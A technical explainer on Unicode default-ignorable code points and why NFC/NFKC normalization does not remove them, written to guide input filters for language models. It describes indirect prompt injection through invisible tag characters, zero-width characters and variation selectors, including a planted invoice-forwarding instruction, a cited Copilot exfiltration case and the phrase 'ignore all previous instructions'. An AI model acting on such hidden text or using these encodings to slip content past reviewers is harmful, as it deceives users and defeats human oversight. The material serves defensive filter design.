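# Default-ignorable Unicode code points: why normalization keeps them and what an LLM input filter should remove

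## How text that nobody sees can reach a language model

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, as well as to punctuation, symbols and emoji, so that different computers can store and exchange the same text. The Unicode Consortium published the current version, 18.0, as *The Unicode® Standard* in September 2026. Most characters in it have a visible shape, but some have none because they are meant to affect how software handles the characters around them. Unicode marks 4,174 of its numbers as "default ignorable", meaning that software that doesn't support them should show nothing in their place.

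A page can contain default-ignorable characters, which a person may not see but a program still reads. An attacker can use them to pass instructions to a language model without the user noticing. Unicode normalization, a standard operation that rewrites text into a uniform spelling, does not remove these characters, so it does not prevent the attack.

### Code points, bytes and properties

Unicode text is a sequence of integers called code points. They range from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal, which gives 1,114,112 possible values. A code point is usually written as "U+" followed by its hexadecimal digits, often with the character's official name in capitals, as in U+0061 LATIN SMALL LETTER A. Not every code point has a character, and a large part of the range is still free for future versions of Unicode.

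To save or send a string, software has to turn its code points into bytes. The usual method on the web is UTF-8, which uses one byte for each ASCII character (unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation), two for other code points up to U+07FF, three for the rest up to U+FFFF and four for anything higher.

Take the word "café" with a zero width space after the last letter. The screen shows four letters, and the string holds this:

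| On screen | Code point | Name | General category | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | U+0063 | LATIN SMALL LETTER C | Ll | 63 |
| a | U+0061 | LATIN SMALL LETTER A | Ll | 61 |
| f | U+0066 | LATIN SMALL LETTER F | Ll | 66 |
| é | U+00E9 | LATIN SMALL LETTER E WITH ACUTE | Ll | C3 A9 |
| (nothing) | U+200B | ZERO WIDTH SPACE | Cf | E2 80 8B |

That is five code points and eight bytes, and the invisible character takes more bytes than any of the letters. UTF-8 encodes it like any other code point in its range, so nothing in the bytes marks it as invisible.

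The Unicode Character Database is a set of machine-readable tables in which programs can look up a code point's properties, such as its numeric value, uppercase form or writing direction. The Unicode Consortium, which publishes the standard, counts more than 100 properties. Programs should rely on these rather than on a character's name or its position in the code charts, both of which can mislead.

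The fourth column of the table shows the most basic property, the general category. Every code point has exactly one, written as a two-letter code. Ll means a lowercase letter, Lo a letter without case, Mn a nonspacing mark such as an accent that sits on the character before it, and Cn a code point with no character assigned. Cf means a format character, which the Consortium's summary describes as invisible but affecting the characters around it.

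A filter can't identify invisible characters by checking whether their general category is Cf (format). U+0601 ARABIC SIGN SANAH, which combines with the digits of a year, belongs to Cf but always has a visible shape, while U+034F COMBINING GRAPHEME JOINER has no shape and belongs to Mn (nonspacing mark). Default ignorable is a separate property that a program has to look up.

### What the screen leaves out

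A renderer (display software plus a font) turns code points into glyphs, the shapes a reader sees. Code points and glyphs don't always correspond one to one, even in everyday text. An Arabic letter takes different glyphs at the start, middle and end of a word, and "f" and "i" may share one joined glyph. A zero width joiner has no glyph of its own, so a renderer that draws nothing for it is working correctly.

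Some characters should stay invisible even when the renderer does not support them. *Implementation Guidelines*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, says that a system with no font for U+0915 DEVANAGARI LETTER KA should draw a box or some other placeholder, because a blank would suggest that the text has no character there. A system that does not support the zero width joiner should draw nothing, since even a system with full support has no shape to show for it. *Display of Unsupported Characters*, the Unicode Consortium's FAQ for developers, gives the same advice for every default ignorable character, which should be completely invisible and have no width if unsupported.

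The rule against drawing these code points is sensible, because a page full of little boxes would not help a reader of Persian or Hindi. But the rule affects only display, and the code points stay in the string. An ordinary space is different. It has a width, so a reader can see the gap and select it with a mouse, and the Unicode Consortium classes it as a graphic character.

Programs that don't display text skip this stage. Python stores strings as sequences of code points, so its length function returns 5 for the example above, and a plain comparison with the four-letter "café" fails. Text sent to a language model isn't rendered either. The application passes the string to a tokenizer, which cuts text into units from a fixed vocabulary. Graves (2026) tested five language models with invisible text in *Reverse CAPTCHA* and calls this an asymmetry in perception, because people see the visible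 text while models work on tokens made from the full input and may pick up the rest.

Readers can reveal invisible characters in software that has a "Show Hidden" mode, which draws a symbol for each one. The Unicode Consortium suggests using such a mode to find format characters that have no effect where they stand, such as the second of two joiners in a row. Someone who suspects a document can check it this way, but few people reading an email have a reason to.

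### The characters involved

Three families of code points matter most for hidden text, along with one small block left over from an abandoned scheme. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, another chapter of the standard, gives the purpose of each.

- Zero-width characters take no space of their own on the line. U+200B ZERO WIDTH SPACE marks a possible word or line break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words; U+200D ZERO WIDTH JOINER and U+200C ZERO WIDTH NON-JOINER make neighbouring letters connect or keep them apart, as Persian spelling sometimes requires.
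- Bidi controls (short for "bidirectional") set or change the direction in which text displays, mainly where right-to-left scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew meet left-to-right ones. There are twelve, among them U+202E RIGHT-TO-LEFT OVERRIDE.
- Variation selectors are invisible marks that pick a particular appearance for the character before them: U+FE0F after the sign "#" selects its emoji version. The pair has an effect only if it is on one of the Consortium's lists, and after any other character the selector changes nothing on the screen.
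- Tag characters occupy U+E0001 and U+E0020 to U+E007F and are mostly invisible copies of ASCII. The Consortium added them for labelling the language of a text, later deprecated that use, and has since reassigned all but one of them to emoji sequences, in practice a few flags.

The tag characters were designed so that software could strictly separate them from ordinary text and a tag could never pass for content. This design also gives attackers a complete, invisible English alphabet.

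### Instructions planted in data

Prompt injection means feeding a language model text that makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page, an email or a file that a model later reads as data while doing another job. Suppose a company's assistant summarizes incoming mail, and one message contains a line telling the reader to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The user asked only for a summary, but the model receives the request and the message as one stretch of text and may act on the line. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a survey of weak points in systems built on language models, describes the same mechanism in retrieved documents and tool output, where the model can mistake strings that an attacker planted for system-level instructions.

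A person might catch a planted line if it is visible, for example when an employee skims a message before passing it on, or when an agent shows a document and asks for permission to use it. These checks don't work against invisible characters, because the model receives text that the person can't see, however carefully they read. The email in the example could contain a friendly greeting, with the line about the invoices written in tag characters after the full stop. A screenshot or printout would show only the greeting, but copying the text would also copy the hidden line. Graves lists copied and pasted text as one of three realistic routes to a model, along with web pages and shared documents.

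Graves also separates attackers by how much they control. A passive attacker can write only the document. An active attacker can also influence the text around it, for instance by supplying the description of a tool that an agent uses, and so can tell the model how to decode the hidden text. This distinction matters because hidden text that reaches a model may not affect it. How often a model interprets invisible text depends heavily on the model, its tools and the hints it gets.

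This kind of attack predates its use on language models. Graves points to earlier work by Boucher and Anderson, who used bidi controls to hide vulnerabilities in program code, so that human reviewers saw something different from what the software processed. For language models, the most concrete early case Graves cites is from 2024, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger used tag characters to slip invisible prompts into Microsoft Copilot and extract data through hidden links.

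### Two spellings of é, and a mistaken assumption

Unicode often has more than one way to write the same thing. The letter é can be the single code point U+00E9, as in the table above, or the plain letter e (U+0065) followed by U+0301 COMBINING ACUTE ACCENT. The two spellings should look and behave the same, but their UTF-8 bytes are different (C3 A9 and 65 CC 81). A program that compares bytes will therefore treat them as different text, and a search for "café" in one spelling will miss it in the other.

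A normalization form solves this by fixing one spelling for each set of equivalent strings. The form NFC turns both versions of é into U+00E9, and NFD turns both into the pair. After normalization, a plain comparison gives the right answer. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) states that equivalent strings should have a unique binary representation.

NFKC goes further than NFC by also replacing many variant characters with simpler ones. A circled digit 1 becomes a plain 1, the joined "fi" character becomes two letters, and the wide Latin letters of East Asian character sets become ordinary ones. This loses information, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Consortium likens NFKC to converting text to capitals, which is useful for some comparisons and wrong for others, and warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

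NFKC does not clean a string of invisible characters. It appeals to people writing input filters because it comes from the Unicode standard, takes a single function call, and undoes several disguises, such as a forbidden word in wide letters. But when the example string spells é in two parts, NFKC reduces its six code points to five by merging the accent with its letter, and the zero width space remains.

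Relying on NFKC to remove hidden text is arguably worse than doing nothing. It changes the visible text, turning 2⁵ into 25, but leaves the hidden text in place, and the line of code that calls it looks like a defence.

### What a sanitizer can do

A sanitizer is code that removes, replaces or flags characters in untrusted text before a model receives it. When it handles invisible characters, it is meant to ensure that the model receives only text a person could have read, which makes the human checks described above useful again. It also helps automated checks. For example, a scan for the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" misses it if there are zero width spaces between the letters, but finds it once they are removed.

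A character filter does not stop prompt injection, because an attacker can write the instruction in plain English and every character will pass. A filter that looks for suspicious wording can catch some of these attempts, but Schwarz notes that attackers can often get around both fixed filters and trained classifiers by rephrasing. A character filter also misses white text on a white page, because the letters are ordinary and only their formatting is unusual.

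A filter can't identify a hidden message from a single code point, because the zero width joiner (U+200D) used in hidden messages also appears in some Hindi words and in family emoji. Graves warns that stripping every zero-width character would damage Indic scripts and emoji, and proposes targeting the specific patterns that hidden messages use. The Unicode Consortium similarly warns that search software that ignores all joiners can erase distinctions that matter to readers of Indic scripts.

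## What the default-ignorable property covers

A filter for invisible text needs a list of invisible characters, but Unicode has no property called "invisible". The closest is Default_Ignorable_Code_Point (DI), a yes-or-no property of every code point. It was designed to settle a fairly narrow question about fonts, so it fits the needs of a filter only approximately.

### Drawing nothing when support is missing

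The Unicode Consortium distinguishes normal rendering, where the software and font both support a character, from fallback rendering, where at least one does not. The default-ignorable property (DI) marks the characters for which software should draw nothing in fallback rendering, instead of the box or other placeholder it draws for an unsupported letter.

The property applies only when software does not support the character. When it does, many default-ignorable characters have visible effects. U+00AD SOFT HYPHEN shows nothing in the middle of a line, but a hyphen can appear if the line breaks there. A bidi control can rearrange a whole line. Others never change the display. U+2060 WORD JOINER only prevents a line break, and U+2061 FUNCTION APPLICATION is for software that processes formulas. The effect can also depend on the neighbouring characters. For example, a zero width joiner between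 two letters "x" does nothing. The Unicode Consortium's technical committee took up a proposal about such misplaced characters in 2026.

An invisible character can still change how the text around it is displayed. A zero width space between a letter and its combining accent breaks the sequence, so the renderer may draw the accent on a dotted circle. Hidden text can leave a visible trace this way, but an attacker can avoid this by placing the hidden text after a full stop.

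The Consortium has separate rules for what to ignore when breaking lines, finding word boundaries, joining cursive letters or sorting, so software doing these tasks shouldn't skip a character just because it is DI. For example, the two zero-width joiners are DI, but a program that ignored them when joining Persian letters would defeat their purpose. The Consortium says that searches differ too much for properties alone to give an exact list of characters to ignore. It generally advises against DI characters in identifiers, such as variable names, and NFKC_Casefold, one of its mappings for comparing identifiers, deletes them.

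The display advice is also not binding on implementers, because it comes from a chapter of guidelines. A program may therefore draw a box for a joiner, or nothing for a character that should have had a box. DI identifies the characters that a display following the advice would hide, but a particular user's screen may differ.

### The list and the rule behind it

The Consortium publishes the DI list in a file called DerivedCoreProperties.txt, part of the Unicode Character Database. It also publishes a rule for building the list from other properties. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Character Database* (2024), a draft of the database's documentation for Unicode 16.0, gives it in this form:

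DI = Other_Default_Ignorable_Code_Point + Cf + Variation_Selector − White_Space − U+FFF9..U+FFFB − U+13430..U+1343F − Prepended_Concatenation_Mark

The first term is a hand-picked set of 3,776 code points that the other terms don't include. The 170 format characters (Cf) and 260 variation selectors bring the total to 4,206. Subtracting white space currently removes nothing, and the last three terms remove 32 format characters that should stay visible, leaving 4,174 code points.

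If the rule and the list ever disagree, the list takes precedence. Whistler (2026), who edits the documentation (Unicode Standard Annex #44), explains that the list in the data file is normative, meaning it defines the property. The rule is provided for information, and the Consortium may reword or correct it. He advises implementers to use the published list rather than rebuild it, "because of the chances for error and divergence when doing so".

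It is easy to derive the property incorrectly. A programmer who subtracts U+FFF9..U+FFFB before adding all format characters (Cf) puts those three back. Another might find Other_Default_Ignorable_Code_Point in a library and mistake it for the whole property, but it lacks the zero width space and the tag characters, which come in through Cf. Whistler warns that such helper properties are incomplete by themselves.

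The status of the rule has confused experienced engineers too. In 2011 Simon Josefsson asked on a mailing list whether a standard for internationalized domain names that referred to DI meant the list in a particular Unicode version, the rule applied to all future versions, or whatever the latest version contained. He had noticed that the rule differed slightly between Unicode 5.2 and 6.0. Davis (2011), a co-founder of the Unicode Consortium, replied in *Default_Ignorable_Code_Point* that the data is normative and the rule for deriving it is not, and that the domain name standard's reference to one version of the file was probably a mistake.

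An outdated copy of the list can cause the same trouble. In Dlang's *Missing characters from std.uni.unicode.Default_Ignorable_Code_Point* (2018), a developer reported characters that seemed to be missing from the D programming language's standard library. About 15 minutes later, the developer withdrew the complaint because the comparison had used a Consortium document from 2002, and the library matched the current data file.

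### Every range in the property

The property covers 4,174 code points in Unicode 18.0. Only 405 of them are assigned: 138 format characters (Cf), 263 nonspacing marks (Mn) and 4 letters (Lo). The other 3,769 are unassigned (Cn).

| Code points | Count | General category | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+00AD | 1 | Cf | Soft hyphen: a place where a word may break |
| U+034F | 1 | Mn | Combining grapheme joiner: affects sorting and the ordering of accents |
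| U+061C | 1 | Cf | Arabic letter mark, a bidi control |
| U+115F..U+1160 | 2 | Lo | Fillers for a missing consonant or vowel in a Korean syllable |
| U+17B4..U+17B5 | 2 | Mn | Khmer inherent vowels, now discouraged |
| U+180B..U+180D, U+180F | 4 | Mn | Mongolian variation selectors |
| U+180E | 1 | Cf | Mongolian vowel separator |
| U+200B..U+200F | 5 | Cf | Zero width space, non-joiner and joiner; two direction marks |
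| U+202A..U+202E | 5 | Cf | Bidi embeddings and overrides |
| U+2060..U+2064 | 5 | Cf | Word joiner and four invisible mathematical operators |
| U+2065 | 1 | Cn | Reserved |
| U+2066..U+2069 | 4 | Cf | Bidi isolates |
| U+206A..U+206F | 6 | Cf | Deprecated format controls |
| U+3164 | 1 | Lo | Hangul filler from an older Korean character set |
| U+FE00..U+FE0F | 16 | Mn | Variation selectors 1 to 16 |
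| U+FEFF | 1 | Cf | Zero width no-break space, now mostly a marker at the start of files |
| U+FFA0 | 1 | Lo | Halfwidth Hangul filler |
| U+FFF0..U+FFF8 | 9 | Cn | Reserved |
| U+1BCA0..U+1BCA3 | 4 | Cf | Controls for shorthand writing |
| U+1D173..U+1D17A | 8 | Cf | Starts and ends of beams, ties, slurs and phrases in music |
| U+E0000 | 1 | Cn | Reserved |
| U+E0001 | 1 | Cf | Language tag, deprecated |
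| U+E0002..U+E001F | 30 | Cn | Reserved |
| U+E0020..U+E007F | 96 | Cf | Tag characters that mirror ASCII, and a cancel tag |
| U+E0080..U+E00FF | 128 | Cn | Reserved |
| U+E0100..U+E01EF | 240 | Mn | Variation selectors 17 to 256, mainly for Chinese characters |
| U+E01F0..U+E0FFF | 3,600 | Cn | Reserved |

Variation selectors and tag characters make up 357 of the 405 assigned characters. The remaining 48 include nearly all the default-ignorable characters that ordinary text in Persian, Hindi, Thai or Hebrew needs, along with some that are now discouraged or deprecated. Unicode has officially discouraged the two Khmer vowels, for example, since version 4.0, a change the Unicode Consortium opened for public comment in 2002. Unicode never removes discouraged or deprecated characters, because old documents may contain them.

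### Why unassigned code points are in the list

About nine in ten DI code points have no character assigned to them. The Unicode Consortium's *Default Ignorable Code Points*, an older text of the relevant part of the standard, gives forward compatibility as the reason. A phone normally draws a box for a code point it doesn't support. If the Consortium later added an invisible format character, every phone with older software would show boxes in otherwise readable messages. To prevent this, the Consortium set aside ranges for such additions and specified from the start that software should draw nothing for code points in those ranges.

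The three reserved ranges are U+2060..U+206F, U+FFF0..U+FFF8 and U+E0000..U+E0FFF. The first is almost full. Unicode added the four bidi isolates to it in 2013, and software that already followed the advice could hide them without an update. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of the UTC 114 / L2 211 Joint Meeting* (2008) record that the committee asked for U+2064 INVISIBLE PLUS to be removed from the hand-picked list for Unicode 5.1, presumably because the new character now qualified through its general category.

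Some default-ignorable characters have been added outside the reserved ranges, including the Arabic letter mark (2013), the shorthand controls (2014) and the fourth Mongolian variation selector, U+180F (2021). Filters and other software with tables older than these characters won't treat them as default ignorable. A filter's Unicode version therefore matters, even though most of the list is there to reduce dependence on the version.

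An attacker can use code points that have no assigned character. For example, U+E0200 is unassigned but can still appear in text, and a display that follows Unicode's advice shows nothing for it. The last range ends with 3,600 reserved code points, far more than a private alphabet would need. A filter that checks only assigned characters would miss a message written in them, although a model might not be able to interpret it either.

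The Unicode Consortium advises software not to delete unknown code points blindly, since the text may come from a system with a newer version of Unicode. A filter that removes the reserved default-ignorable ranges may therefore delete a legitimate format character that a later version of Unicode assigns there.

### Where the general category misleads

Many programmers expect invisible characters to be format characters. That holds for only 138 of the 405 assigned DI characters, about a third.

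Most of the others are variation selectors. Unicode classes them as nonspacing marks because they attach to the character before them, as an accent does. A filter that deletes everything in Cf leaves all 260 in place. Of these, 256 form a numbered series, one for each byte value, so a run of them can encode any text or file. Deleting all nonspacing marks would remove them, but it would also remove Arabic vowel marks, many of the vowel signs Hindi needs, and the accent from any é stored as a letter plus a separate accent.

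The four Hangul fillers are unusual because they are classified as letters. Unicode can write a Korean syllable as a sequence of parts: an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. If a part is missing, as when a textbook shows a vowel alone, a filler takes its place so that software can still recognize the syllable. Because fillers stand in for letters, their general category is Lo. Python's test for alphabetic text returns true for U+3164 HANGUL FILLER, so a form that uses this test to require at least one letter in a username will accept a name that looks blank. Some fonts give this filler a width, so the reader sees a gap.

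Thirty-two format characters are not default ignorable. The Unicode Consortium notes that this may surprise implementers and explains why each group of them is excluded.

- The 13 prepended concatenation marks always have a visible shape. U+06DD ARABIC END OF AYAH, for example, encloses the number of a verse in the Quran.
- The three interlinear annotation characters, U+FFF9 to U+FFFB, mark where an annotated text begins, where its annotation starts and where both end. The annotation might be the pronunciation of a Japanese word. If an unsupporting program hid the marks, the word and its pronunciation would run together as one piece of text.
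- The 16 Egyptian hieroglyph controls, U+13430 to U+1343F, arrange signs into groups, for instance by stacking one above another. Without a visible mark in place of an unsupported control, a reader could easily misread the result.

A filter that removes all format characters (Cf) would damage some Arabic text but keep the variation selectors. A character's category can also change. According to Whistler, U+200B ZERO WIDTH SPACE was originally a space character (Zs), and the Consortium reclassified it as a format character to distinguish it from real spaces.

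### Blank characters outside the property

Some characters can look empty without being default ignorable. White space is the most common kind, and the Unicode Consortium notes that no white-space character is DI. The 25 white-space code points include the tab, the no-break space and the wide U+3000 IDEOGRAPHIC SPACE. A reader may not be able to tell which of them produced a gap, so a sequence of different spaces can still encode a message that a DI filter won't remove.

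The Unicode Consortium's *PropList-6.0.0.txt* (2010) lists U+180E MONGOLIAN VOWEL SEPARATOR among 26 white-space code points, but it is now a format character and default ignorable. Whether a routine for trimming spaces removes it therefore depends on how old the routine's Unicode tables are.

Another group is the 65 control codes, at U+0000..U+001F and U+007F..U+009F, which the Unicode Consortium keeps for compatibility with older standards. Six, such as the tab and the line feed, count as white space. The rest include the null character, backspace and escape. Unicode leaves their functions to other standards, and what they do depends mostly on the software that receives them.

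Private-use characters are code points to which the Unicode Consortium will never assign a meaning. There are 137,468 of them, and any two parties can agree on what to use them for. A company might assign its logo to one and distribute a font that includes the logo. Nobody else can know what the character represents.

The Unicode Consortium left controls and private-use characters out of the default-ignorable property "to avoid security problems". If software can neither interpret nor display one of these characters, it should draw a fallback glyph so that the reader can see that it is there. The same applies to surrogates, the code points U+D800..U+DFFF, which exist only for the UTF-16 encoding and do not belong in valid text.

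This argument does not fit the reserved ranges well. Software that receives a reserved code point cannot interpret it either, yet the Consortium wants it hidden because it intends to put invisible characters in those ranges. It has no say over what a private-use character may become. That distinction is reasonable for display, but for a filter both are unexplained content in untrusted text, and of the two, DI covers only the reserved code points.

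U+2800 BRAILLE PATTERN BLANK belongs to none of these groups. It represents a braille cell without raised dots, and Unicode classes it as a symbol. It normally appears as a blank the width of any other braille cell. It is neither white space nor DI, so functions that trim spaces and filters built on the DI property both leave it in. Keeping it out of DI makes sense for braille, because a system without a suitable font should show that a cell is missing.

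### From "ignored in processing" to "ignored in rendering"

The property originally had a broader purpose. *Derived Character Properties* (Davis 2002), part of the Unicode 3.2 documentation, described it as identifying characters that programs should ignore "in processing" unless they explicitly support them. The rule was also simpler. It combined the hand-picked set with all format characters, controls and surrogates, then excluded white space. An early copy of the hand-picked set survives in Perl's source code. It has five ranges, one of which still includes the interlinear annotation characters, but it contains none of the Hangul fillers.

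The Unicode Technical Committee, which decides on character properties, began making exceptions almost immediately. In 2002 it removed the Arabic end-of-verse sign U+06DD from the default-ignorable set, according to Unicode Consortium minutes. It then invited public comment until June 2003 on whether the interlinear annotation characters and U+FFFC OBJECT REPLACEMENT CHARACTER, which stands for an embedded object such as a picture, should be default ignorable or have a visible form. The outcome of this review, Public Review Issue 5, was that none of these characters should have the property, according to the Unicode Consortium.

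The Unicode Consortium had already changed the definition in the text that accompanied the question. It described default ignorables as code points to ignore "by default in rendering" and did not mention processing in general. But the controls and surrogates stayed in the property for several more years as a remnant of the earlier definition.

In January 2008, Davis proposed removing them from the property, along with the noncharacters, 66 code points that Unicode permanently reserves for internal use (*Default Ignorables*, 2008). He argued that any of these in a text points to a problem, so a reader should see a missing-glyph box. He also said they were included when default ignorables were meant to be ignored in general processing. According to the Unicode Consortium, the committee agreed the next month, and the change appeared in Unicode 5.1. That April, on a mailing list about domain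 names, Davis called the change a one-time cleanup to get the property into good shape for internationalized domain names (*Reserved general punctuation*, 2008).

In November 2009, the text-rendering developer Behdad Esfahbod quoted a passage from the standard in the GNOME desktop project's bug tracker. The passage still asked software to ignore unassigned code points in the reserved ranges "in processing and display". A reader of that passage could reasonably expect later stages of a program to skip these characters. The current definition doesn't support that expectation, and a program may pass the characters on unchanged.

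Later changes mostly concerned the visible exceptions. The Unicode 5.2 rule that Josefsson quoted in 2011 listed six Arabic and Syriac code points individually. By 2024 the Consortium had replaced that list with a property, Prepended_Concatenation_Mark, which also covers similar marks from later versions. It had also added the Egyptian controls to the exceptions.

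## Why NFC and NFKC leave these characters in place

The advice to draw nothing for a default-ignorable character applies to renderers. Normalization works on the stored string and does not use the default-ignorable property (DI). It depends on a character's decomposition mapping and combining class, which leave all but two of the 4,174 DI code points unchanged.

### Decompose, reorder, recompose

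The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, the chapter of the standard that contains the formal algorithm, defines four normalization forms: NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD. NFKD makes the same replacements as NFKC but leaves accents separate from their letters. All four forms begin with the same two steps, and NFC and NFKC add a third.

The first step is decomposition. The Unicode Character Database gives some characters a decomposition mapping, an equivalent sequence of one or more characters. The program replaces each such character with its mapping and repeats this until there is nothing left to replace. All four forms apply canonical mappings, which connect two spellings of the same thing, such as é and e plus an accent. Only NFKC and NFKD also apply compatibility mappings, which connect a variant to a plainer character, such as a circled 1 to a 1. Decomposition doesn't change a character that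 has no mapping.

Next, the program puts accents and similar marks into a fixed order. Every code point has a combining class, a number from 0 to 254. For a mark, it roughly reflects the position relative to the letter: ordinary marks above have class 230 and ordinary marks below have 220. Nearly everything else has class 0, and the Consortium calls a code point with class 0 a starter. The program swaps two neighbouring code points A and B if

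ccc(A) > ccc(B) > 0

where ccc is the combining class, and repeats this until no such pair remains. A starter can't meet the condition on either side, so it never moves and no mark ever moves past it.

The third step, recomposition, rejoins letters and marks. Starting from the second character, the program looks back from each character C to the nearest starter L. If Unicode has a composite character equivalent to L followed by C, and nothing between them blocks the combination, the program replaces L with the composite and deletes C.

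For example, ḋ (U+1E0B, a d with a dot above) followed by U+0323 COMBINING DOT BELOW decomposes into three code points: d, dot above and dot below. Their classes are 0, 230 and 220, so the program swaps the dots. Recomposition then merges the d with the dot below into U+1E0D and leaves the dot above as a separate mark, because Unicode has no single character for a d with both dots.

Decomposition can't delete a character, because a decomposition mapping must contain at least one character. Reordering only swaps neighbours. The third step, composition, does "delete C from the sequence" in the Consortium's wording, but by then C is already part of the composite, and converting the result to NFD brings it back.

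Normalization could therefore change a DI character only if the character had a decomposition mapping, had a combining class above 0, or were part of a composite. All 4,174 have combining class 0. The format characters, letters and unassigned code points must have class 0 because only combining marks can have a higher one, and the Unicode Character Database also assigns class 0 to each of the 263 nonspacing marks. No composite contains a DI character, and only two DI characters, both Korean fillers, have a decomposition mapping.

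The normalization rules also cover reserved code points. By default, a code point with no entry in the data maps to itself and has combining class 0, so normalization preserves a message hidden in the unassigned range above U+E01F0, just as it preserves one written in tag characters.

### Eleven code points before and after

Suppose an attacker writes this string, or someone carelessly copies it from a web page: "pay", a zero width space, "ment", a no-break space, a circled digit one, and the variation selector U+FE0F. A reader sees "payment ①". The string has 11 code points, all with combining class 0.

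| Code points | Count | Decomposition mapping | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, a, y | 3 | none | unchanged | unchanged |
| U+200B ZERO WIDTH SPACE | 1 | none | unchanged | unchanged |
| m, e, n, t | 4 | none | unchanged | unchanged |
| U+00A0 NO-BREAK SPACE | 1 | compatibility, to U+0020 | unchanged | U+0020 SPACE |
| U+2460 CIRCLED DIGIT ONE | 1 | compatibility, to U+0031 | unchanged | U+0031 DIGIT ONE |
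| U+FE0F VARIATION SELECTOR-16 | 1 | none | unchanged | unchanged |
| Total | 11 | | 11 | 11 |

NFC leaves the string unchanged because it contains no characters with canonical mappings to decompose, no marks with a combining class above 0 to reorder, and no pairs that recompose into a single character. NFKC applies the two compatibility mappings, each of which replaces one character with another, after which there is still nothing to reorder or recompose. Here, NFD gives the same result as NFC, and NFKD the same as NFKC.

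NFKC also has a side effect on the last character. The circled digit followed by U+FE0F is not on the Consortium's lists of valid pairs, so the selector does nothing in the original string. NFKC replaces the circled digit with an ordinary 1, and 1 followed by U+FE0F is a valid pair that selects the emoji version of the digit. A filter that looks for variation selectors that have no effect would therefore flag this one in the original string but accept it in the NFKC version.

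A program can also test whether text is already normalized instead of normalizing it. Unicode's Quick_Check property supports this test by giving each code point a value of yes, no or maybe for each normalization form. The test is much faster than normalizing, and most strings pass or fail on the first reading. The example string passes for NFC because every code point in it has the value "yes". A message written entirely in tag characters also passes, because it is already normalized in all four forms.

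### Why the output looks clean

NFKC leaves both invisible characters in the example, and they still take up six bytes in UTF-8. The result can look cleaned because "payment ①" now prints as "payment 1" and the UTF-8 encoding shrinks from 18 bytes to 15. All three lost bytes come from replacing the no-break space and the circled digit.

The no-break space probably adds to the confusion. It is one of the first troublesome characters that many programmers meet, because it looks like a space but makes comparisons fail. Unicode has 17 characters in its general category for spaces (Zs), and NFKC turns 15 of them, including the no-break space, into the ordinary space. The other two are the ordinary space itself and a space for the medieval Irish script Ogham, which has no mapping. U+200A HAIR SPACE, a very thin gap, becomes an ordinary space, but the next code point, the similarly named U+200B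 ZERO WIDTH SPACE, stays because it has no mapping. Someone who tests a sanitizer with a few odd spaces could easily conclude that it handles invisible characters.

NFKC turns the wide letter ａ (U+FF41) into an ordinary a because Unicode defines a compatibility mapping between them. The tag character U+E0061, an invisible copy of the letter a, has no such mapping, so NFKC leaves it unchanged.

In each of these successes, normalization replaces a visible character, or a space that has width, with a plainer one. A test set of only such characters doesn't show how normalization treats characters that have no plainer version.

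### The two Hangul fillers

U+3164 HANGUL FILLER and U+FFA0 HALFWIDTH HANGUL FILLER are the only DI characters that any normalization form changes. A loop comparing each of the 4,174 DI code points with its four normalized forms finds no others. NFC and NFD leave both fillers unchanged. NFKC and NFKD turn both into U+1160 HANGUL JUNGSEONG FILLER, which stands for a missing vowel in a Korean syllable. U+FFA0 maps to U+3164, which in turn maps to U+1160.

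U+3164 and U+FFA0 have compatibility mappings because they come from older Korean character sets, and the mappings lead to their modern counterpart, U+1160. That character is also default ignorable, so NFKC replaces one invisible character with another. U+1160 doesn't merge with its neighbours either, because only the Korean vowels from U+1161 to U+1175 can combine with a consonant into a single syllable character.

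NFKC does not help a website that accepts a lone U+3164 as a username, because it converts the character to U+1160, which looks just as blank and which Unicode also classes as a letter. A blocklist that contains U+3164 but not U+1160 catches the character in the original text but misses it after normalization.

NFKC destroys a hidden message in one case. If someone writes in binary with U+3164 for 0 and U+FFA0 for 1, NFKC turns every digit into U+1160, which erases the message but leaves the same number of invisible characters. An attacker can avoid this by using any two of the other 4,172 DI code points, because normalization keeps all of those distinct.

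All four normalization forms preserve the number and order of a string's DI characters, including the fillers. Normalization doesn't create any, because no other character has a DI character in its mapping.

### Invisible characters that block normalization

An invisible character can also stop normalization from combining the characters on either side of it. For example, NFC normally merges the letter e and a following U+0301 COMBINING ACUTE ACCENT into é. If U+200D ZERO WIDTH JOINER comes between them, NFC leaves all three code points unchanged.

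The cause is the rule about blocking in the third step. A character C can't combine with an earlier starter A if there is a character B between them and

ccc(B) = 0 or ccc(B) ≥ ccc(C)

The joiner has combining class 0, so it blocks the accent from combining with the e. The nearest starter before the accent is now the joiner, and Unicode has no composite of a joiner and an accent.

The Unicode Consortium defines a combining character sequence as a base character followed by marks, and allows the two zero-width joiners inside it. The accent in the example therefore still belongs to the e. A renderer that follows the definition can draw an ordinary é, and the reader may notice nothing. Most other invisible characters, such as U+2060 WORD JOINER, end the sequence and may leave a visible dotted circle.

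Three different strings can thus appear as the same é: the single character, e followed by a combining accent, and e followed by a joiner and then the accent. NFC merges the first two but keeps the third distinct. A program that normalizes both its search term and the document, as the Consortium intends, will still miss a "café" spelled the third way. If the program removes the joiner after normalizing, the e and its accent remain separate characters, so the text is no longer in NFC. This is partly why the order of stripping and normalizing matters in a filter.

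Blocking also affects Korean text. Korean software may store a syllable as separate letters, which NFC joins into one code point. For example, U+1100 and U+1161 become 가 (U+AC00). If a zero width space separates the letters, NFC leaves all three code points in place.

### What deletion would lose

Normalization is meant for comparing strings. Two strings are canonically equivalent if their full canonical decompositions are identical, and compatibility equivalent if their full compatibility decompositions are identical. If normalization deleted the zero width space (U+200B), "payment" with that character after "pay" would match plain "payment", even though the two strings are not equivalent under either definition.

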